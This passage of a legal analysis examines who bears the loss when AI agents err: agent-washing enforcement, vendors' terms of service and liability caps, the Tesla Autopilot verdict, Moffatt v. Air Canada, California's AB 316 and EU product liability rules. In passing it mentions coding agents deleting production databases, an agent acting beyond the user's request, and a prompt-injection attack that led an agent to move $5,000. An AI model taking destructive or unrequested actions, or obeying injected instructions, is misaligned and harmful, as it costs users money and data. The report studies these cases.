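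The SEC used similar reasoning about Presto's earlier units, which ran on technology from a supplier called Hi Auto. Presto had said that these eliminated human order taking too. The SEC found that it had no adequate basis for saying so, because it didn't know in detail how much human help Hi Auto's system needed. A company that sells an agent built on somebody else's technology could easily make the same mistake. (Whether a vendor has to pay for harm done by an agent that really does work alone is a matter for other laws.)

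### Claims that someone can check

Most of the claims that caused trouble for these companies were specific enough to test:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| "Without human intervention" (Nate) | The share of purchases in which a person did any of the work |
| "Eliminat[es] human order taking" (Presto) | The share of orders that a person entered |
| "Requires zero management" (Air AI) | The hours a customer spends on scripts and corrections |
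| "Reviews contracts" (an example from Chandrasekhar and colleagues) | The number of contracts reviewed and errors missed |
| "Assists with analysis" (their example of a vague claim) | Very little, since a spreadsheet does this too |
| "Works like a teammate" (an invented example) | Nothing, because teammates vary |

Even a testable claim should specify whose involvement counts. Presto's rate left out its contractors, and "zero management" left out the customer.

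Courts tolerate vague praise, which gives vendors a reason to prefer it. Suppose two companies offer the shop owner an email agent. The first publishes a test in which its agent answered 82% of 5,000 emails without human involvement. The second calls its agent a "tireless teammate". If the first agent answers only 60% of the emails in her shop, she can point to the published figure, and a regulator can ask for the test records. She would have no such figure to compare with the second agent's results. The first vendor has taken a legal risk by telling her something useful, and she may well choose the second because its description sounds better.

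Vague wording doesn't fully protect a vendor. The SEC found "non-intervention" misleading even though it was ambiguous, because investors read it in the obvious way. The FTC likewise considers an advertisement's overall impression, not only its literal meaning. But these cases give little guidance about phrases like "digital labor" or "Sit back", because none of them concerned a slogan for an agent that mostly works. Presto and Nate depended on concealed workers, and Air AI's software often couldn't make a phone call.

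### Advice to define "agent"

Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise companies to agree internally on what "agent" means before using the word in public. The definition should at least distinguish agents that plan several steps or have authority to act from ordinary automation, text generators and assistants that can use other software. A company that says its agent needs only limited supervision should have test results and records from real use, and should document which steps a person must review. If an agent needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company, the company shouldn't market that function as autonomous.

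The memo's advice is sensible, and Presto's executives could have used it in October 2022, when they were arguing over what to call their automation rate. It would help buyers less. Companies following it would share the definition among their own departments but wouldn't have to publish it, so two vendors could both comply and still mean different things by "agent". A cautious company could also comply by deleting its specific claims, which takes less work than testing them.

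Chandrasekhar and colleagues warn that a company that relies on real agents can mislead investors by failing to disclose that the agents make mistakes or depend on human review. This risk encourages disclosure in reports to investors, but probably has less effect on product pages.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents plainly do work. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October 2026 that the agency had sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

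Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays details from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also asks for marketing materials, which would let the FTC compare what the company advertised with its own records. That request doesn't mean the FTC suspects either company of agent washing. The reported focus is on safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, and no public document accuses Anthropic or OpenAI of inventing autonomy.

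On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, and as of that report it had made no finding against either company.

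## Who bears the loss under the terms of service

Air AI's customers could complain that the company had misled them. If an agent really does work alone but pays the wrong supplier, the customer usually has to start with the contract she accepted when she signed up. It probably contains a disclaimer, which says the vendor doesn't promise that the product will work properly, and a liability cap, which limits how much the vendor will pay if it is at fault. It may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover claims made against the other. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but few people sue over a subscription, so the contract's wording often determines who pays.

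### What Microsoft's Copilot users agreed to

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can carry out tasks as well as chat. In the terms of use for the consumer version, which took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) defines "Actions" as tasks "that Copilot takes on your behalf at your request". It tells users that "you are solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences".

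The surrounding clauses protect Microsoft further. Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind and doesn't promise that Copilot will operate as intended. If a purchase through Copilot goes wrong, the user has to settle it with the merchant, her bank or her card company. She also agrees to indemnify Microsoft against claims and legal fees relating to her use of Copilot. If she asked Copilot to write to a former tenant, it sent something defamatory, and the tenant sued Microsoft, she would owe Microsoft its lawyers' fees under the indemnity.

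The words "at your request" leave some room for argument. If she asks for a printer cartridge and Copilot orders a printer, she could say she never requested the printer, so ordering it wasn't one of "those Actions". Microsoft could reply that she asked Copilot to shop and the order resulted from that request. Even if she won that argument, the other clauses would still apply.

In April 2026, social media users noticed another sentence in the same terms: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Microsoft called this "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing and said it would change the wording in its next update. Microsoft's explanation is partly right, since versions going back to 2023 had described the services as "for entertainment purposes". But Microsoft added the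 exact sentence, including the word "only", in October 2025, when it rewrote the terms to make them "clearer and simpler".

Microsoft listed terms for Copilot Actions among its additions that October, so the clause on Actions isn't legacy language. Microsoft wrote it with an agent in mind, and removing the entertainment line wouldn't affect it. ITPro's report doesn't mention the clause, which matters far more than the entertainment line to someone whose agent has just spent her money.

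Microsoft's next large revision was to its Services Agreement, the general contract for its consumer products, which also covers Copilot. In its summary of the changes that took effect on 30 September, Microsoft (2026) says it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The summary doesn't mention entertainment or responsibility for Actions.

The agreement also limits users to direct damages of up to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, a page on a site that automatically archives companies' terms. Users also agree not to let the AI services take actions "without appropriate human oversight" when the result could seriously affect, among other things, anyone's finances or legal position. It may be unclear whether a user who lets Copilot handle a bill while she makes dinner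 has met that condition.

### The business version

Some criticism of the entertainment clause applied it to the wrong product. The clause is in Copilot's consumer terms, which don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, unless a particular app or service says they do. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) compared the clause with the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

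The terms for businesses are more balanced in some respects and harsher in others. As of July 2026, Microsoft made a customer responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent it created with Microsoft's AI services, even if it started from Microsoft's own template. If a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical damage, the customer used it at its own risk and had to indemnify Microsoft against any resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. There was no cap on what the customer might owe.

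Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces, provided they left the safety systems on and did not use the output in a way they should have known was likely to infringe. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists two amendments since July to the section on AI use, the second on 15 November, and describes both as clarifications.

The two versions may be getting harder to tell apart. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Microsoft had begun to combine its consumer and business Copilot apps, with a colour cue to show which kind of account is in use. Microsoft says that people can sign in to the new app with a personal account, a work account or both, and that the accounts remain separate. Which contract applies presumably depends on the account, so an employee might want to check which one is in use before asking the app to place an order.

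### Other vendors' terms

OpenAI is more specific about supervision. At the end of September 2026 it added terms for its autonomous agents, which it calls Dots. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, users must give a Dot clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what it does, and they are liable for the transactions it makes. OpenAI defines agents as systems that work "independently", but it can cite the duty to monitor against anyone who relied on that definition and left a Dot unsupervised.

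OpenAI also gives duties to people who build GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, for others to use. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, as of June, require the builder to ensure that any outside service connected to the GPT follows OpenAI's rules for developers. OpenAI calls these connections "Actions", a word that Microsoft's contract uses differently.

Anthropic warns that Claude's "actions may not be error free", according to ITPro. In a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, it also tells users to make sure, before Claude acts on another company's service, that they have the authority to allow it and that it complies with that company's terms.

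The difference between consumer and business terms may matter even more with Anthropic. In lpcvoid's forum thread about the Copilot terms, one commenter quoted the version of Anthropic's consumer terms shown to visitors from Europe. It forbids commercial use and excludes liability for lost profit or business, even on the Pro plan. If the quotation is accurate and current, a European shop owner who runs her business on that plan is in breach of contract even if Claude makes no mistakes.

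Some of the bluntest clauses come from smaller vendors, and PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects several of them. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in vendors' terms, so it benefits if readers find them alarming, but it quotes much of the wording directly. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". That wording covers actions the user didn't request, a case that "at your request" leaves open in Microsoft's terms. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, appears to accept some of the risk.

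| Vendor | Who answers for the agent's actions | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (October 2025) | The user alone | Check information before acting on it |
| Microsoft, business services (July 2026) | The customer, for agents it builds | Keep people and property reasonably safe if the service fails |
| OpenAI, Dots (September 2026) | The user, for transactions | Instruct, limit and monitor the agent |
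| Docker | The customer | Defend Docker against other people's claims |
| Splunk | Splunk for defects, the customer for misuse and poor oversight | Review and approve the agent's actions |

Google assigns responsibility similarly on its help page for auto browse, although a help page isn't necessarily part of the contract. Barry, in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, finds that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic likewise take no responsibility in their terms for how people use or act on what the AI produces.

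### Clauses written for text

Microsoft advises consumers to "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act". This advice is fair for a chatbot, because a user who reads in Copilot's answer that a bill is due can look at the bill before paying it.

She can't follow that advice when an agent pays the bill, because she isn't the one acting. Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, told Barry that vendors' disclaimers assume software is a tool whose operator controls its output. He said "Agentic AI breaks that logic entirely".

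If a permission prompt shows the user the payee and the amount before the agent pays, and she approves them, it is easier to justify holding her to the payment. But Microsoft's clause on Actions makes no distinction between an Action she approved and one she never saw. A vendor with a clause like this could remove a prompt in a software update, and the user would be just as responsible for a loss but have less chance to prevent it.

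The usual exclusions also apply to the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the international law firm Clifford Chance, points out that technology contracts commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses. One of its examples of a faulty agent is a coding agent that deletes a database. A customer in Crane's position could therefore find her main loss excluded, whatever the size of the cap.

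An agent can also harm people other than the vendor's customer. If someone whose booking vanished in the PocketOS deletion had sued the rental firm, and the firm had sued PocketOS, PocketOS would have wanted an indemnity from the agent's vendor. Clifford Chance says standard indemnities usually cover only intellectual property claims, if anything, and don't typically extend to an agent's actions.

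The customer may be unable to find out what happened. Older software contracts contain little about access to an agent's logs or help with an investigation, because a person used to give the commands and could explain them. Clifford Chance warns that a business may have to justify an agent's behaviour to a regulator or a court without any right to the records that would explain it.

### A $20,000 mistake

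Suppose the shop owner has paid $30 a month for the past year for an agent that pays her suppliers. The agent then sends $20,000 to a company whose name resembles a supplier's. The recipient has closed its account, so she asks the agent's vendor to cover the loss.

If the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, she can recover at most $360 of the $20,000 payment, or 1.8%, and she bears the rest. Ten subscriptions for her staff would raise the cap to $3,600. She would need 56 subscriptions to cover the whole payment, and a shop with 56 people using an agent probably makes larger payments.

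She would get the $360 only if the vendor were liable, and to establish that she would have to overcome the disclaimer and any clause that makes her responsible for the agent's actions. The $20,000 would probably count as a direct loss. But if she needed that money for Christmas stock, the sales she missed would probably count as lost profits, which the contract is likely to exclude.

Liability caps vary between vendors. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI caps its liability to consumers at the past twelve months' payments or $100. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* puts the cap for businesses at twelve months' payments. For the Gemini API, which developers use to build on Google's models, ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets Google choose between refunding up to twelve months' payments and supplying the service again.

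| Contract | Cap | Most she could recover at $30 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, consumer | The fee for the month of the loss, or $10 if free | $30 |
| OpenAI, consumer | Twelve months' payments or $100 | $360 |
| OpenAI, business | Twelve months' payments | $360 |
| Google, Gemini API | Twelve months' payments, or the service again | $360, or no cash |

These figures apply the caps to an imaginary subscription, and the contracts cover different products. The figures for OpenAI are less certain than those for Microsoft and Google because they rely on ConductAtlas's summaries, which are written by a language model and aren't always consistent. One page lists the $100 minimum for OpenAI's business customers as well, though it would affect only very small ones.

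A cap based on past payments also leaves new customers with the least protection. Under a plain twelve-month cap, a customer who signed up last month and has paid $30 could recover only $30 for the same $20,000 mistake. New customers probably also know the least about what the agent might do.

### The bank's terms

Banks have begun to write terms for agents too. PromptArmor quotes JPMorgan Chase's terms of use, which make whoever deploys an agent "responsible for any actions or errors" it causes, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". If the $20,000 came from a Chase account, the shop owner may have accepted responsibility for it to both the agent's vendor and the bank.

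Chase's position is understandable, because it didn't choose the agent and can't easily tell an instruction the owner wanted from one her agent invented, since both arrive through her login. If anyone should share the loss with her, the agent's vendor is more closely connected to the mistake than the bank is, but her contract with the bank can't require the vendor to pay.

Prompt injection is a harder case for Chase. In Lassiter and Bent's example, an attacker got a user's agent to move $5,000 out of her account. Her only mistake, if she made one, was using the agent. Chase's clause would still seem to make her responsible for the transfer, although payment law may give her rights that a contract can't remove.

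Chase also requires agents to identify themselves, to label their traffic "clearly and deterministically", and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human, and it can cut off an agent's access at its discretion. PromptArmor objects that no language model can follow such rules with perfect reliability. This is a good objection to the rule about truthful answers but a weaker one to the rule about labels, because ordinary software around the model could add the labels every time. The user can't inspect the traffic herself, so she has to trust the vendor to follow both rules. Under Anthropic's clause on other companies' services, she is still the one who should make sure that Claude's access complies with Chase's terms.

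Customers can face another gap in liability when a vendor builds on another company's model. ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated voices and other media, relies heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to PromptArmor, ElevenLabs's terms for images and video exclude all liability for output from outside providers' technology. A customer harmed by that output can't easily claim against ElevenLabs and may have no contract with the company that made the model.

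### Reasons for limiting liability

Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer at the contract-software company Agiloft, told Barry that AI terms come from the standard contract for business software, which caps damages and omits warranties. Businesses have accepted such contracts for decades. AI vendors add that nobody can guarantee their models' outputs because the outputs are probabilistic.

Vendors also can't see much of what their customers connect to an agent. Cursor had no way of knowing that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a readable file. A vendor that had to pay for every loss would be insuring systems it had never inspected, and a customer whose losses were fully covered would have less reason to check her agent's payments.

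Price is the other main reason, and its strength depends on how often agents fail. If one customer in 1,000 suffers a $20,000 loss each year, covering those losses would cost $20 per customer, which a vendor charging $360 a year might well afford. If one in 50 does, it would cost $400 per customer, more than the subscription. Vendors are better placed than their customers to know which rate is closer to the truth. A vendor's claim that its agent rarely makes serious mistakes implies that it could cover them cheaply. The vendor might reasonably answer that some losses run to millions of dollars, and that one bad update could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

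These are good reasons for some limit on liability, but weaker reasons for making the customer solely responsible, because the customer doesn't control the model. Clifford Chance observes that the vendor largely controls how an agent behaves within the permissions the customer sets. The terms could divide the risk the same way, making the vendor responsible for the agent's errors and the customer responsible for the permissions.

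Splunk comes closest to this. On PromptArmor's reading, Splunk is liable for defects in its AI features, for its own gross negligence or misconduct, and for breaking its explicit obligations. Customers have to review and approve the agent's actions, and indemnify Splunk for claims caused by their misusing the agent, configuring it badly or failing to supervise it. How much liability Splunk has accepted depends on what counts as a defect. If its agent works as designed and still shuts down the wrong server, Splunk could argue that occasional bad decisions are normal for a language model. A customer who approved the shutdown without reading it might also have to indemnify Splunk for any resulting claims.

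Microsoft's copyright promise suggests another way to share the risk. Microsoft takes on copyright claims against customers who keep the safety systems on and behave sensibly. An agent vendor could make a similar promise, for example to cover mistaken payments up to a fixed sum for customers who haven't turned off the approval prompts. The vendor would then have a financial reason to design prompts that people read.

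Large customers can already ask for better terms. Khater suggests they negotiate a warranty of accuracy for their particular use, a partial indemnity for serious errors, and a duty on the vendor to disclose known problems. Barry writes that large financial institutions have the power to demand all three, but most aren't using it. Khater expects insurers to change the contracts before regulators do, because insurers will want vendors to share the risk before they cover a customer's losses. Barnwell is less hopeful and thinks many vendors will shift most of the risk to customers "for a time".

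The shop owner can't negotiate with a vendor over a $30 subscription, so Clifford Chance's advice to limit what an agent can do is more useful to her. She could give the agent a separate bank account with no overdraft and keep $2,000 in it. Its largest possible payment would then be a tenth of the one in the example. She would have to top up the account by hand, and each time she would have a reason to check what the agent had paid.

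## When the law overrides the vendor's disclaimer

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The people who came to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion had never accepted Cursor's or Railway's terms, so no disclaimer in those contracts could take away any claim they had. The law also limits the terms a contract can impose on people who did accept it. In England, for example, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, even if the customer agreed to it. Courts are much more willing to enforce caps on liability for financial losses between businesses.

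Someone harmed by an agent may have claims against three parties. The vendor that makes or sells the agent may be liable for a defective product. A business that deploys it, perhaps to answer customers, may be liable for carelessness or a broken promise. An individual user who gives it a task or approves its actions may be personally liable for negligence, although an employer usually has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work. The shop owner is both the business and the user when she runs the agent herself.

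The most thoroughly argued dispute of this kind is over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Tesla sold the system under that name but told drivers in the manual to watch the road at all times. A jury and a regulator have both considered the name together with the warning.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which lists the facts both sides largely accepted.

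Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The dashboard showed a notice that the car wouldn't brake while he was pressing the pedal. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. About a minute after the notice, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake.

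McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the sign. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely, with or without Autopilot. But he had also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

In the three months he had owned the car, it had logged 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

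Tesla's manual limited Autopilot's steering feature to highways and similar roads and required "a fully attentive driver", yet the software let drivers turn it on almost anywhere, including this two-lane country road. But in one promotional video, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

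### What the court sent to the jury

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom decided which of their claims a jury could hear. A claim has to meet a lower standard to reach a jury than to establish that Tesla was liable.

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about distracted driving, because everyone knows it is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's choice of name and Musk's claims made that debatable. The test was what a reasonable consumer would understand, so it didn't matter whether McGee had seen any of the publicity.

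Bloom also distinguished an instruction from a warning. The car's screen displayed instructions to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but it didn't tell McGee he might kill someone if he didn't. Under Florida law, a warning has to make the danger apparent. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat a claim about its warnings. The plaintiffs replied that the electronic manual was hard to reach on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the point to the jury.

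Their claim that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. The two people standing beside a parked car had not relied on anything Tesla said.

The evidence about the name "Autopilot" was weaker than Bloom's ruling might suggest. The plaintiffs' own expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

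### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury found that McGee's negligence and a defect in the car were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* puts the jury's total award at $329 million. Of that, $129 million was compensation, and Tesla owed a third of it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The remaining $200 million of the award was punitive damages, all against Tesla. McGee had settled with the victims separately, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

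Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial and has since settled at least four other Autopilot cases. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

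Tesla appealed, and in July business groups and three states filed briefs supporting it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane can cause collisions when the hazard isn't real. It warns that a company punished for adding one safety feature without adding three more will stop adding safety features.

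The argument about standards is serious, because under Florida law a product is judged by the technology of its time, but it is weaker for the first feature. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Bloom also cited expert evidence that Tesla had the technology to do this.

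The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify them. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the whole judgment reversed or at least the punitive award reduced. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending.

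If the verdict survives, it will establish that a driver's admitted fault doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer. It won't show how much the name mattered, because the jury assigned Tesla a single percentage of fault for everything it did wrong. The case also didn't test a disclaimer, since the victims had no contract with Tesla. The victims were bystanders, which may have helped the plaintiffs. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

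### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, could act against Tesla over its advertising without waiting for a crash. In November 2023 it accused the company of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

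An administrative judge agreed and, according to the Daily Dot, thought the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" would probably lead a reasonable consumer to believe that the car could drive safely without anyone giving the road their "constant, undivided attention". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, according to its 16 December announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales.

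Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It avoided a suspension by also dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing in February, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Tesla has sued to overturn the finding. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that everyone who bought or used the features had seen "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. Tesla also objects that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied mainly on one law professor. The objection about witnesses has some force, but the argument about disclaimers describes the same combination of a bold product name and careful small print that the DMV objected to.

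Buyers seeking refunds have had less success. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group. The court did so for lack of proof that every buyer had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, and it didn't find the statement true.

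The results differ largely because each kind of claim requires different proof about who saw the marketing:

| Claim | Who had to have seen or relied on the marketing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, by the crash victims | The victims themselves | Dismissed |
| Failure to warn, by the crash victims | Nobody in particular | Went to the jury, which found against Tesla |
| False advertising, by buyers as a group | Every buyer in the group | Group status lost |
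| Misleading advertising, by the DMV | Nobody in particular | Violation found, names changed |

### From cars to software agents

Parts of the Tesla case could apply to software agents. A vendor that tells users to supervise its agent may still be liable for the agent's design. Bloom's distinction between instructions and warnings is also relevant. OpenAI's terms tell users to monitor a Dot, which is an instruction. Google's help page for auto browse says that Gemini might buy something without permission, which is closer to a warning.

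A vendor's knowledge of how people use its product could matter even more. Tesla had logs showing that McGee kept ignoring the road, and Anthropic found in a trial that testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. A plaintiff could use such results to argue that a vendor knew its approval prompts offered little protection. Anthropic could answer that it changed its default because of the results. The legal risk might discourage less careful companies from running such trials.

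The user of an agent may be harder to blame than the driver of a car, though. McGee had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and the law required him to be looking. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and nobody had a legal duty to watch for it.

Most importantly, someone died in the Key Largo case. American product liability law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses, which it leaves to contracts, and courts there have not settled when software counts as a product. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the liability cap the shop owner accepted will probably still apply.

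### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim against a business over its chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

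Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

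The decision doesn't settle that companies are responsible for their AI, though it is often cited as if it did. It doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer, not an action the software took. Whoever supplied the chatbot wasn't a party, so the tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a vendor. It also didn't rule on whether a disclaimer would have worked. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

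### California's AB 316

A California law known as AB 316 has prohibited a similar defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers vendors, businesses and individual users.

The law creates no new right to compensation. An injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for the claim. Defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing that the AI caused the harm, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it, or showing that someone else was at fault.

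The last of these defences limits the law's effect on vendors considerably. When an AWS service failed, Amazon blamed "user error" and didn't say that Kiro had acted on its own. A vendor can still argue user error in a California court, and a clause that requires the user to supervise the agent might help. AB 316 doesn't mention disclaimers or liability caps, so it leaves a customer's contract with the vendor unchanged.

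### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes much further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software, and it explicitly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

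Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers should help people who can't get an agent's logs.

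Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a slogan like "Sit back" could raise the level of safety the public is entitled to expect, even if the victim never saw it. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

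The manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person by contract. It also can't pay less because somebody else, such as a careless user, contributed to the damage, though it can pay less, or nothing, if the injured person was at fault.

The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work, for any data used for work, or for purely financial loss. The directive therefore wouldn't have helped Lemkin or Crane, whose databases belonged to businesses, and it wouldn't help someone whose browser agent bought the wrong flight.

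It also doesn't apply to an agent that was already on the market by 9 December, unless the vendor changes it substantially afterwards. Vendors update agents so often that lawyers will probably argue over which updates count.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates supervision directly, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, override their decisions and stop them. A business that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

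The act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and most coding, shopping and email agents aren't high-risk. It relies on fines and gives no one a general right to compensation. It could help an injured person indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

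These duties were set to begin in August 2026. An amendment passed that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### A heater switched on at night

Suppose the shop is in Ireland and sells heaters that connect to the internet. In January 2027 the owner buys a newly released agent that answers customers and resets their heaters remotely. A customer asks for a reset, and the agent proposes switching on a different customer's heater. An employee approves this without reading it. The second customer has left a towel on the heater, and the towel catches fire.

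He burns his hand, which costs him €8,000 in treatment and lost wages. The fire ruins his €3,000 sofa and damages a laptop with his family photos, which a specialist charges €500 to recover. He had also bought a spare heater for €60 because the agent told him he could return it within 90 days, although the shop allows only 30. The fire makes the local news, and the shop loses €20,000 in profit.

| Loss | Who could claim | From whom | Main difficulty |
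|---|---|---|---|
| Burned hand, €8,000 | The customer | The vendor or the shop | Proving a defect (vendor) or carelessness (shop) |
| Sofa, €3,000 | The customer | The vendor or the shop | The same |
| Family photos, €500 | The customer | The vendor or the shop | The same, and no claim on the vendor under the directive if he used the data for work |
| Spare heater, €60 | The customer | The shop | Showing what the agent told him |
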